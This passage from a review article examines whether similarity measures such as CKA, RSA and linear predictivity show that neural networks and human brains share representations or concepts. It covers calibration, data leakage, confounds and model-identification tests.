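*From Plato to Aristotle*, which followed in October, disputes the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, as long as no two distances are equal. In the pretrained models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as the nearest-neighbour score at k = 1. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all combinations, but the paper found no established trend with model size. Since only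 these remaining links could show that global structure converges, this is a strong objection to that claim.

The same paper also questions whether calibration really removed the trend in CKA. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends on whichever pair has the highest baseline, which may not be the pair that produced the highest score. Suppose that a small model's best layer scores 0.50 and a large model's best layer scores 0.55, both with a baseline of 0.05. Suppose also that each model has another layer with a higher baseline but a lower score, and that these baselines are 0.20 and 0.40. With the higher baselines as thresholds, the calibrated scores are:

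| Model | Best score | Threshold from the best layer itself | Calibrated | Threshold from the layer with the highest baseline | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Large | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The larger model matches better at its best layer, but calibrating the maximum reverses the order.

*From Plato to Aristotle* found this pattern in real models. For the three sizes of LLaMA-1, the rank correlation between size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In two other families, it fell from about 0.9 to 0.18 and −0.02. It stayed near 0.9 in a fourth family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. Fixing the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, did not change the sign of the calibrated trend in any of the four families.

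The procedure of Gröger and colleagues is sound for testing whether any pair of layers matches better than chance, but it can mislead when comparing how well different models match. Choosing the layer beforehand is safer for that comparison. It remains unclear whether global convergence occurs.

The two papers conflict on debiased CKA, which should have settled the matter because its baseline is zero at every layer. Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation between debiased CKA and language ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, calibration changed the trend of debiased CKA with model size by 0.06 or less in every family. The first result pools all the models and the second is within families, but this doesn't obviously explain the difference. With 1,024 stimuli, the chance scores of debiased CKA are so close to zero that calibration should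 hardly change either result.

The trends can also depend on how researchers handle a few extreme activations. With the capping that Huh and colleagues used, agreement at the middle layer rose with model size in one family of language models, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. When *From Plato to Aristotle* left out the capping, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. The reversal therefore affects even the nearest-neighbour trend, which no correction for chance has removed. Each family has only a handful of sizes, so none of these correlations is very reliable alone.

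### Chance and scale in comparisons with people

All of these results compare networks with other networks, so they are not evidence about whether networks match human brains or judgements. The same sources of error can still affect comparisons between networks and humans.

The chance baseline depends only on the shape of the data, so it applies to voxels as well as to network units. Brain studies often use few stimuli. If a network layer and a brain region both have an effective dimension of 20, their CKA on 96 images would be 20/95, or 0.21, by chance. Noise that differs from voxel to voxel raises the effective dimension of the recordings, which raises the baseline and weakens any real match. Comparing CKA between a noisy region and a clean one is therefore unreliable without a correction. Studies that use RSA, such as the comparison of the 907 photographs, don't have this problem.

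Choosing the best layer, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* does, can inflate any similarity score, including RSA. Repeating the search with shuffled stimuli would show how much of the score comes from this choice.

The dispute about scale matters more for shared concepts. The THINGS collection contains 1,854 kinds of object, so a dog's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 0.5%. If a network and a group of people agreed on all ten, both would probably place the dog among wolves, foxes and other mammals. But the collection has only one entry for dogs, so no nearest-neighbour score on it could show whether the network and the people draw the boundary of DOG in the same place. Testing that would require many dogs and many animals that are nearly dogs.

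Agreement among networks also does not show that they agree with people. Vision and language models might share broad categories because the world is divided that way, or because people chose the photographs and wrote the captions. In the second case, the networks could have learned human categories from the data, which would make a match with people more likely at the coarse level. But two networks can also agree because they share training data or have similar designs, and both differ from people in the same way. Only a comparison with human data can distinguish these cases.

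## Does predicting brain activity from a network show a shared code?

Many well-known claims that networks resemble brains rest on linear predictivity, which measures how well a weighted sum of a network's features predicts brain responses to new stimuli. A high score is rarely due to chance, but a network can predict a voxel's responses well without sharing the brain's code, which would require representing the same stimulus features and organising them in the same way.

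### From an audiobook to a score

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, used brain scans of 51 people who had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes each. They gave language models the transcript and compared the two as follows:

1. For each word, they recorded the activation of every unit in the model.
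2. Blood oxygen rises and falls over several seconds after a word. They spread each activation over time along a standard curve for this delay, then took its value every two seconds, when the scanner made an image.
3. For each of 26,164 voxels, they fitted ridge regression weights on seven of the nine runs. They used an eighth run to choose the penalty on large weights.
4. They predicted the voxel's responses in the remaining run and correlated the predictions with the real responses. They did this nine times and averaged the correlations.

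Many studies also divide the result by a noise ceiling. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, estimated a ceiling of 0.32 for recordings of people reading sentences, and the best model scored 0.65 after the division. The model's raw correlation was therefore about 0.21, so its features accounted for roughly 4% of the variance in the responses.

*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* used the consistency between animals as the ceiling. Its best networks reached 90% of this ceiling, compared with 56% for VGG16, a deeper network that earlier studies had used. The paper concludes that the mouse visual system is most like a fairly shallow network that learns from low-resolution images without labels.

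The most cited result for language comes from Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings in 2021. According to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), they found that GPT2-XL, which was trained to predict the next word, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set of recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, and even untrained models predicted it surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that the Transformer design may itself make a network more brain-like.

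These conclusions assume that the part of the brain signal a model predicts reflects language processing. A high score could also occur because the regression had many features to choose from, because information leaked from the test data, or because the model encodes simple properties of the text.

### A rich set of features

Regression can predict brain activity well from network features that only loosely match the brain's. For example, a voxel might respond to animals in general, while a network has units for fur, feathers and fins but none for animals. A weighted sum of those units could still predict the voxel's response well.

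The more independent features a network has, the more likely it is that some mixture of them will predict a voxel's response. Suppose natural images vary in 100 independent, equally strong properties, and a voxel's response depends equally on ten of them. A network that encodes ten random properties will include one of the voxel's ten on average, so with enough stimuli it will account for about 10% of the variance. A network that encodes 50 random properties will account for about 50%, even though it is no more likely to encode the voxel's properties than any others.

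Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, tested whether this happens with real networks. They measured the effective dimension of 568 layers from image networks, some of them untrained. They then used each layer to predict recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that had seen 3,200 pictures of objects. Layers with a higher effective dimension tended to predict responses to held-out pictures better, and they also tended to predict human brain scans better. The trend remained after Elmoznino and Bonner controlled for layer depth and network size.

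The scores still mean something despite this result. Trained networks had a higher effective dimension than untrained ones, and layers with a higher dimension were also better at learning new categories of picture. Visual cortex may also need many dimensions to learn new categories. But if a network's score is high because it has many features, the score is weak evidence that the network has the brain's particular features.

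The score also depends on the strength of the features, because ridge regression shrinks the weights of weak directions most. A network therefore scores best if the voxel's response lies mostly along its strong directions. This can happen because a few strong directions match the brain closely or because many together happen to cover the response, and the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Linear fitting can also make different models hard to tell apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* simulated people's choices from one of 20 vision models, and the fitted scores identified the right model less than 80% of the time.

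### Leaks between neighbouring moments

A test on held-out stimuli is fair only if the brain responses to them are independent of the responses used to fit the model. But brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. If a researcher shuffles the sentences of a text before splitting them into fitting and test sets, a test sentence will often have its neighbours in the fitting set, and a model can predict the response to it just by representing neighbouring sentences similarly.

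The effect can be large. Suppose each passage has four sentences, and half of the variance in a voxel's response is shared by all the sentences of a passage. A model given only the passage each sentence belongs to can predict the response to the fourth sentence from the responses to the other three, and will account for 37.5% of the variance (0.5² divided by 0.5 + 0.5/3). If the researcher holds out whole passages, the same model will account for none of the variance.

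Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that this had happened in the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used. They concentrated on a set in which people read short passages, one sentence at a time. They built a baseline with no information about language, which gave similar lists of numbers to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated lists to sentences from different passages.

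With shuffled sentences, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments in the set. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. In another set, where people listened to stories, the baseline explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

Shuffling also changed which layers of the model seemed most brain-like. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled sentences, but its middle layers scored highest when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

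Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to 44 models and extracted their activations in several ways. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted brain activity significantly better. A correlation appeared only when they included static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and are worse at predicting both the next word and brain activity. This removes the main support in these recordings for the claim that the brain works by predicting words.

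Hadidi and colleagues don't apply this verdict to the whole field. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled its data. Studies with more data and longer stories often find that models that predict the next word better also match brain activity better. But Pasquiou and colleagues, who tested on whole runs of the audiobook, found no reliable relation between the two across different kinds of model.

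### Sentence length and position

Holding out whole passages doesn't remove properties that recur across passages. Brain responses may differ between long and short sentences, and between opening and closing ones. A network that encodes length and position can predict these differences without representing what any sentence means.

Even an untrained network encodes a sentence's length and its position in the passage. The units of GPT2-XL apply a non-linear step that turns inputs averaging zero into outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations over all the words of a sentence, so this positive part grew with the number of words. The model also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. These vectors are random before training, but they still give sentences at the same point in a passage similar totals. Length and position accounted for 98% of the variance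 that the untrained model explained in one experiment and all of it in the other, so the model's score is not evidence that the Transformer design is brain-like.

To find out how much of a trained model's score such features explain, researchers fit the brain data with the simple features alone, the model alone and both together. For example, suppose that the model explains 4% of the variance, the simple features 3%, and both together 4.5%. The model adds 1.5 points to the simple features, so they account for the other 2.5 of its 4 points, or 62.5%. Feghhi and colleagues added features to the baseline one at a time and measured the share of trained GPT2-XL's score that it accounted for:

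| Features in the baseline | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + one fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| + separate vectors for different senses of a word | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Hadidi and colleagues found similar results in the other recordings. Position and word rate (the number of words in each measurement) accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in electrode recordings of people reading 52 sentences word by word, and nearly all of what it explained in the story recordings. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of the voxels for the passages, 4.7% of the electrodes and none of the brain regions recorded during the stories.

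These figures seriously weaken claims that the brain and GPT2-XL process context in the same way. They weaken claims about shared concepts less, because a word's fixed vector carries information about its meaning. If such vectors explain much of a model's score, the model and the brain may well share information about word meanings. But the evidence for this in the reading data is modest. Position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what the fixed vectors explained, and adding the vectors to position and word rate significantly improved predictions in only 7.6% of voxels.

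In many of the electrodes, activity builds up over the course of a sentence. Earlier work linked this buildup to the reader assembling the sentence's meaning, so position is not always just a nuisance variable. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether position predicts brain activity because the brain tracks position or because a text's content changes with position.

### What remains after controls

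Comparing a network with an untrained copy controls for the effect of its design. In the audiobook data, Pasquiou and colleagues found that the best untrained models reached an average correlation of only about 0.063 in the most reliable voxels. One of these models gave each word a fixed random vector, so most of the score probably came from similar brain responses to repetitions of the same word.

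Training raised the average correlation by 0.015 for static word embeddings, 0.031 for an older recurrent design, and about 0.045 for GPT-2 and BERT. For the three designs that use context, training helped most in mostly the same brain areas, and these overlapped little with the areas where the untrained models did best. This is good evidence that models learn something from text that helps predict brain activity, though it doesn't identify what they learn.

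The training data also seem to matter. Parra tested three networks that had a similar design and training objective to the language models but were trained on proteins, and found no match with the brain. If sentence length alone produced the scores, we would expect these networks to match the brain to some extent. But removing information about word position from the language models lowered their scores by up to 0.4. This could be because the models lost information about grammar, or because they encoded sentence length less accurately.

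Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to isolate information about how words combine. They used data from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. They compared how well GPT-2 predicted brain activity when it received the words in order and when they scrambled each stretch of 20 words. Scrambling keeps the same words, so any drop in the brain score must come from losing information that depends on their order.

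Scrambling also makes the next word harder to predict, so Merlin and Toneva further trained a second version of GPT-2 on other parts of the chapter. They stopped when scrambling hurt its next-word predictions about as much as it hurt the original's. Scrambling still lowered the second version's brain score more than the original's in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. Merlin and Toneva suggest the difference comes from information such as who does what to whom, which distinguishes "Harry throws the broom" from "The broom throws Harry".

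Word rate can't easily explain this result, because every word appeared for half a second and scrambling didn't change the number of words. But the argument assumes that brain scores rise linearly with next-word prediction. Merlin and Toneva cite Schrimpf and colleagues for this. That earlier result failed when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, but Merlin and Toneva also found a correlation of 0.61 in their own data. The effect was smaller in larger models, possibly because the chapter was too short to teach them much.

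Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, looked at timing instead. They used ten hours of magnetoencephalography recordings from three people listening to audiobooks. This method can follow brain activity as each word unfolds. They predicted language models' activations from the brain recordings, the reverse of the usual direction. Early layers matched the brain best soon after a word began, and deeper layers did so later. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. The pattern was absent in untrained models and in a trained model that saw each word without its context.

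Sentence length seems unlikely to produce this order. Raugel and colleagues conclude that the models and the brain follow a similar path of computation. But two systems could produce the same order by moving from the word itself to its meaning in context, yet carry out each step differently. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, but that neither word predictability nor information compression explained which layers scored best. It concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared mechanisms.

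### A stricter set of tests

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, combined several controls in a procedure called L-PACT. To pass, a model has to meet four conditions, and the result has to hold up across people and recording sessions:

- It predicts held-out responses better than a baseline of nuisance features and better than the best of eight control versions, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time.
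- Its pattern of matches across brain sites resembles the pattern of matches among the sites themselves.
- Removing information about one process, such as how surprising a word is, harms the prediction of the matching brain responses more than of others.
- Its score is high enough relative to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 combined comparisons met any of the four conditions for passing. Under looser rules, many comparisons would have passed. For example, 196 of the 414 predictive comparisons beat the nuisance baseline but not the best control.

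This is a preprint by a single author, who reanalysed data that others had already processed. The six models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 comparisons came from one set of recordings. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation. Unrelated features would normally give a positive correlation about half the time, so the processing or the fitting procedure may have pushed the scores down.

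The criteria also make failure likely. A model must beat the best of eight controls, which biases the test against it, just as picking its best layer biases the test in its favor. Some controls, such as scrambling the word order or swapping the layer labels, also keep much of the model's real information. A model whose word meanings matched the brain could fail simply because another of its layers predicted the brain equally well.

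Jia checked that the procedure could detect real structure. Simulated data with a built-in signal met all four conditions. In one data set, one person's brain recordings from different runs met the condition about patterns across sites, but Jia did not show that real brain recordings could meet all four conditions together. The result is a good reason not to rely on raw prediction scores, but it is weak evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common.

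### Information in common

If a network predicts a voxel's response to whole passages held out from fitting, and adds to what sentence length, position and an untrained copy of the network predict, then some of the information in that response is also available in the network as a weighted sum of its features. Raugel and colleagues define a neural representation in similar terms, as "linearly readable information".

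For the concept DOG, successful prediction comes closest to the weakest of the five claims, that an observer can recover a distinction from either system. If a network's features predict a voxel that responds to dogs but not to lorries, an observer can use those features to tell dogs from lorries. The network might still place dogs nearer to lorries than to wolves, because the regression can give a large weight to one faint feature that separates dogs from lorries. The prediction also does not show that the network uses this feature when it classifies a picture or continues a sentence.

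Comparing several brain regions at once gives a stricter test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* examines whether a network that matches one visual region also reproduces that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks that seemed equally good at matching a single region differed sharply on this test.

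## Can systems that work differently get the same high score?

Researchers test whether high scores can be misleading by comparing systems they have built to differ in a known way, since they cannot check this directly for a network and a brain. Some have trained networks to use different features of the same pictures. Others have treated a known network as if it were the brain, then tested whether they could identify it from a score.

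### Different features, same distances

Two systems can match in RSA while representing different features of the stimuli, if those features happen to vary together. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that represents only how objects' surfaces reflect light and another that represents only their shape. A light bulb resembles a glossy balloon in both respects and differs from a dog in both. If all the objects follow this pattern, the two systems represent the same pairs of objects as similar, so they match in RSA.

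Such a pair of features is called a second-order confound. An ordinary confound occurs with a category, as grass does if every dog in a set of photographs stands on a lawn. With a second-order confound, the distances between stimuli on one feature also correlate with their distances on the other.

Suppose gloss and shape each take only two values. Each system assigns two objects a distance of 0 if they match on its feature and 1 if they differ.

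| Stimulus set | Pairs alike in gloss | Pairs alike in shape | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb, balloon, dog, wolf | Bulb–balloon, dog–wolf | Bulb–balloon, dog–wolf | 1 |
| Light bulb, tennis ball, dog, porcelain dog | Bulb–porcelain dog, tennis ball–dog | Bulb–tennis ball, dog–porcelain dog | −0.5 |

The systems are the same in both rows, so the score falls only because the new set includes a matte round object and a glossy dog-shaped one. Dujmović and colleagues use the term "mimic effect" for a match between systems that use different features, and "modulation effect" for the way the score depends on the stimulus set.

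They produced both effects with two mathematical functions. They used imaginary objects with two numerical features, drawing 50 from each of two clusters that stood for birds and bicycles. One function calculates the similarity of two objects from the straight-line distance between them, as exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls. The other uses the cosine of the angle between the objects, measured from the origin. The distance-based function in effect places the objects in a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the angle-based one places them on a circle.

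The centres of the two clusters were at (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 apart with an angle of 76° between them. The distance-based and angle-based functions therefore both give birds a higher similarity to other birds than to bicycles, and the two tables of similarities correlated strongly. Two other clusters, for dogs and aeroplanes, had centres at (1, 1) and (8, 8). These are also 9.9 apart, but the angle between them is 0 because they lie in the same direction from the origin. The distance-based function still separates dogs from aeroplanes but the angle-based one doesn't, so the correlation between the two tables was low.

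### Networks that read a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether the same thing can happen with real pictures by training copies of the image network VGG16 on small photographs of ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships. They trained one copy normally and measured how far apart it placed the classes. They then added one pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on its class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.9 with the normal network's distances between classes. If the normal network put dogs near cats and far from ships, the dogs' pixel would be near the cats' pixel and far from the ships'.

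Another copy of the network, trained on the altered photographs, learned to use only the pixel. It classified new photographs perfectly when they contained the pixel and performed near chance when they didn't. The normal network did equally well with and without the pixel. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between these two networks was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks.

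Dujmović and colleagues tested whether the two networks might have learned similar representations and differed only in the final classification step. They trained further networks with the pixels in other positions, so that the distances between the pixels were unrelated to the normal network's distances or ran in the opposite direction. These networks also relied on the pixel, but their RSA scores were much lower, so the high score came from the arrangement of the pixels. On photographs without a pixel, all the networks that relied on the pixel scored low.

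The choice of test pictures probably made the match easier. Dujmović and colleagues computed the score on 50 photographs, using the five from each class that produced the most typical responses. This gives more influence to distances between classes, which the pixels reproduced, and less to differences among the dogs or among the ships.

### Pixel readers that match monkeys and people

The next study replaced the normal network with existing recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a small white patch to each picture, positioning the patches to follow the distances between categories in the recordings. In RSA, a network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained normally on a large collection of photographs and then on these pictures.

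This is less surprising than it sounds, because eight categories give only 28 distances, and many patterns of 28 distances can be imitated by choosing where to place eight patches in a plane. However, using all 3,200 pictures separately gave similar results. The monkeys had also seen the original pictures, without patches. In an ordinary study both systems see the same pictures, so a confound would have to be already present in those pictures.

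The last study avoids part of this problem because the pixel positions did not come from brain data. It used recordings from human inferior temporal cortex and pictures in six categories: human bodies, human faces, animal bodies, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand to follow the hierarchy of these categories, so that pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies.

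On 92 test pictures, networks that read these pixels matched the human recordings as well as a normally trained network did, on average across five pixel arrangements that followed the hierarchy. When the pixels were in random positions, the score was significantly lower.

Of the four studies, this one is the strongest evidence about practice because it shows that a rough hierarchy of six categories is enough to equal a normal network's score on a widely used set of pictures. We can therefore learn very little from an RSA score on these pictures about how a network distinguishes a face from a body, since any feature whose distances follow the same hierarchy could produce the match.

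But the pixel-reading network does have something in common with the brain. The researchers built a human classification into the positions of the pixels, and an observer could use the network's activations to tell animate things from inanimate ones. On the altered pictures, the two weakest claims about a concept such as DOG would be true of the network: its activations contain a recoverable distinction, and they arrange the items in a way that matches the brain's. The score correctly measures this match, but it would be wrong to infer that the network uses the same features as the brain or would sort unaltered pictures the same way.

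### Do confounds explain published scores?

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether second-order confounds exist in the picture sets other researchers use, or whether these confounds produced any published score. But elsewhere in the paper they call the mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable". The same four researchers argue in a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, that such confounds likely exist in past and current datasets.

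Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and they differ from aeroplanes and ships in all three. A network that used only texture could therefore match a brain that relied mainly on shape. This makes such confounds plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of a typical score they account for.

Testing on held-out pictures would not reveal the problem if the confound affects the whole collection. Regression can only remove features the researcher has thought of. Dujmović and colleagues suggest removing possible confounds from the pictures and checking how much the scores change. They admit that this is difficult with natural photographs, which contain millions of features.

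Other simulations show that RSA can miss differences even when nobody has arranged the stimuli to imitate another system. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) created two artificial brain regions and varied how similarly they responded to the same properties of the stimuli, but the RSA scores hardly changed. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared pairs of small networks trained to compute known features of their inputs. Networks that compute the same features should score as most alike, but RSA could be misleading when some features influenced the representations more than others.

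*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared RSA with a measure that uses only the information relevant to a classification task. In a simulation, RSA soon levelled off because correlations irrelevant to the task outweighed the relevant ones. But in recordings from monkeys, the two measures correlated positively. Networks with higher accuracy on a standard image test matched the monkeys less well on both measures.

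### What RSA's defenders say

According to Dujmović and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argued in 2019 that geometry is useful because it leaves out how information is distributed over individual nerve cells. Two groups of cells can have the same geometry even if different cells carry the information, and a brain region that reads all the cells in a group could extract the same information from either. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* similarly defends the table of distances as a complete account of the information available to any linear decoder, which takes weighted sums of the responses.

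Dujmović and colleagues agree that ignoring which cells carry the information is often useful, but they object that RSA also ignores which stimulus features the information is about. They still recommend using RSA to compare recordings with a table built from an explicit hypothesis, for instance that differences in brightness explain the responses. The difficulty arises when both tables come from complex systems whose features nobody knows.

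A defender of these scores could also argue that a representation's content consists of its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that similarity would then depend on which pictures are used, since the same two systems can match on one set and not on another.

The argument from linear decoders has the same limitation. A decoder could learn to recognise dogs from the pixel-reading network's responses to altered photographs, but it would fail on unaltered ones. The table of distances describes the information available about the tested stimuli, but a concept also has to apply to stimuli that weren't tested.

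### Can a score identify a known network?

Han and colleagues used one of six image networks in place of the brain and tested whether similarity scores could identify which one it was. In all but one case, the matching candidate had the same design as the target but came from a different random start. The six networks had quite different designs. Some used convolution, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. One used attention, which combines information from distant parts of the picture, and another had recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network.

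CKA gave the correct design the highest score for every target, though some incorrect designs scored nearly as high. Linear predictivity usually ranked the correct design first too, but it failed for several layers in three of the networks. For instance, it matched layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who made this mistake with brain recordings would wrongly conclude that the brain region used recurrent connections.

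The test was easier than a real brain study, because the targets had no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues therefore left out the target's own design and asked only whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 attention networks with three targets. The two types didn't differ significantly in CKA at 15 of the targets' layers, or in linear predictivity at 10.

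They also found that AlexNet, an early image network, predicted recordings from monkeys' brains about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The comparison is rough because recorded nerve cells and network units are different things to predict. But it suggests that scores from present methods may already be near the highest that even the correct model could reach, so a high score cannot show that a network has the brain's design.

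Han and colleagues report that the scores often identify the right network under ideal conditions. But their success depends on the target and the pictures, and some basic differences in design barely affect the scores. This is a serious problem for claims about how the brain is built, but a smaller one for claims about concepts, because a convolutional network and an attention network could in principle sort dogs from other animals in the same way.

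### Can judgements identify the right model?

In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan ran a similar test with similarity judgements and added realistic noise. Their data were the odd-one-out choices from the THINGS collection. The procedure was:

1. Fit each of 20 vision models to people's choices, by finding the linear transformation of its features that best predicts them.
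2. Take one of the fitted models and use it to generate artificial choices.
3. Fit all 20 original models to these artificial choices from scratch.
4. Check whether the model that generated the choices predicts new ones best.

A model chooses among pictures a, b and c by comparing their similarities. The probability that it picks a as the odd one out is:

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

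Here S_bc is the similarity of b and c after the transformation, and T sets how random the choices are. Suppose a is a lorry, b a dog and c a wolf. If the dog and the wolf have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, the model picks the lorry 79% of the time when T is 1, and 58% of the time when T is 2. Avitan and Golan set T for each model to match the variability of human choices. When 30 people judged the same pictures, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other 29 people 67.8% of the time.

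In 600 simulations for each amount of data, the procedure identified the right model less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than 50% with 100,000, and still less than 80% with 4.2 million. Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time.

The mistakes often involved one model, a version of CLIP trained to match images with text, which predicted the choices better than the model that had generated them. Adding ten more candidates lowered the success rate to about 70%. Even identifying the type of training (with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text) succeeded only 73.7% of the time.

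The fitting explains much of this, because the transformation moves each model's geometry closer to the human one and so removes some of the differences between the models. Choices generated by the models that had to change most were often easier for other models to predict. Limiting every model to its 500 strongest directions did not help, so the extra adjustable weights in models with more units were not the cause.

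Avitan and Golan identified models more accurately when they allowed less fitting, but the models then predicted people's choices less accurately. They also report that *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* correctly identified brain areas from realistic recordings using RSA without fitted weights. Their result is therefore a strong objection to choosing the most human-like network by its accuracy after flexible fitting, but not to similarity scores in general. It doesn't show how often the same mistake would occur with brain recordings, which have a different kind of noise.

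As with brain recordings, a good fit shows that a network contains the relevant information, but not that it organises the objects as people do. In real studies, the candidates never include the right answer, which is the human system itself.

### Different units, same geometry

RSA with Euclidean distances and CKA both ignore rotation, so they cannot detect some differences in what individual units represent. Without any stretching, the elephant, mouse, lorry and thimble from the earlier example can be represented by one unit for animacy and one for size. After a 45° rotation, one unit responds to the sum of animacy and size and the other to their difference. The distances are unchanged, so both scores are 1. But switching off the size unit in the original system makes the elephant and mouse indistinguishable, while switching off the difference unit in the rotated system makes the mouse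 and lorry indistinguishable.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how units were organised in networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They trained 20 small networks normally and others with an additional objective that made units preferring the same digit respond more alike. This objective produced more specialised units, while accuracy remained above 98%.

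The table compares the two kinds of network. The first three rows give their similarity to the normally trained baseline.

| Measure | Normal training | Specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Spread of attribution over units (entropy) | 5.92 | 5.76 |
| Overlap of attribution between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

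Bertram and colleagues propose using a measure of organisation alongside RSA and CKA. It treats each unit as a point and compares how the units group by their responses. Attribution estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's score for a particular digit, based on the unit's activation and the effect of a small change in it. An entropy of 5.92 corresponds to an even spread over about 372 of the 800 units, and 5.76 to about 316. The specialised networks therefore used somewhat fewer units for each digit and shared fewer of them between digits.

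RSA and CKA did not detect this change, but when Bertram and colleagues made the additional objective five times stronger, RSA with the baseline network fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936. The evidence about blur is weak, because the difference was significant when they averaged over several levels of heavy blur but not at any single level. The objective also sharpened the units' responses, so the grouping of units may not have caused the differences by itself.

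Bertram and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in recordings from mice. They selected about 100 nerve cells at a time, either spread across the whole range of response types or bunched into ten groups of similar cells. In the retina, the average RSA score with the full population was 0.89 for the spread-out samples and 0.95 for the bunched ones. In visual cortex, the scores were 0.91 and 0.93. A high score therefore doesn't show that a sample includes every kind of cell in the population.

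They acknowledge that RSA and CKA were not designed to show that two systems use the same circuits. They criticize researchers who draw that conclusion anyway.

### A different concept or only a different mechanism?

Two systems could share the concept DOG and still have very different parts. Both kinds of digit network sort ordinary digits almost equally well, so they differ mostly in mechanism. The effect of blur would matter more if it proved reliable, since a system with the concept of a 7 should be able to apply it to many blurred 7s.

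Using different features is a more serious difference, but it does not always mean having different concepts either. A blind person may recognise dogs by touch and barking, and a sighted person mainly by their appearance. Both can have the concept DOG because they pick out the same animals and draw the same conclusions about them. A network that used texture where people use shape could also share part of the concept, as long as the two features continued to pick out the same things.

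The pixel-reading network fails this condition. The pixel it relies on coincides with dogs only in photographs that the researchers altered, and without it the network performs near chance. The network would presumably classify a ship as a dog if the photograph contained the dogs' pixel. The high RSA score did not reveal this difference in what the network counts as a dog.

A wider set of stimuli can reveal such a difference, as the network's low scores on unaltered photographs show. A pure rotation would stay hidden with any stimuli, but it matters less to whether two systems share a concept, because a linear classifier that reads all the units can sort the stimuli equally well in both.

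## How far does the choice of stimuli decide the result?

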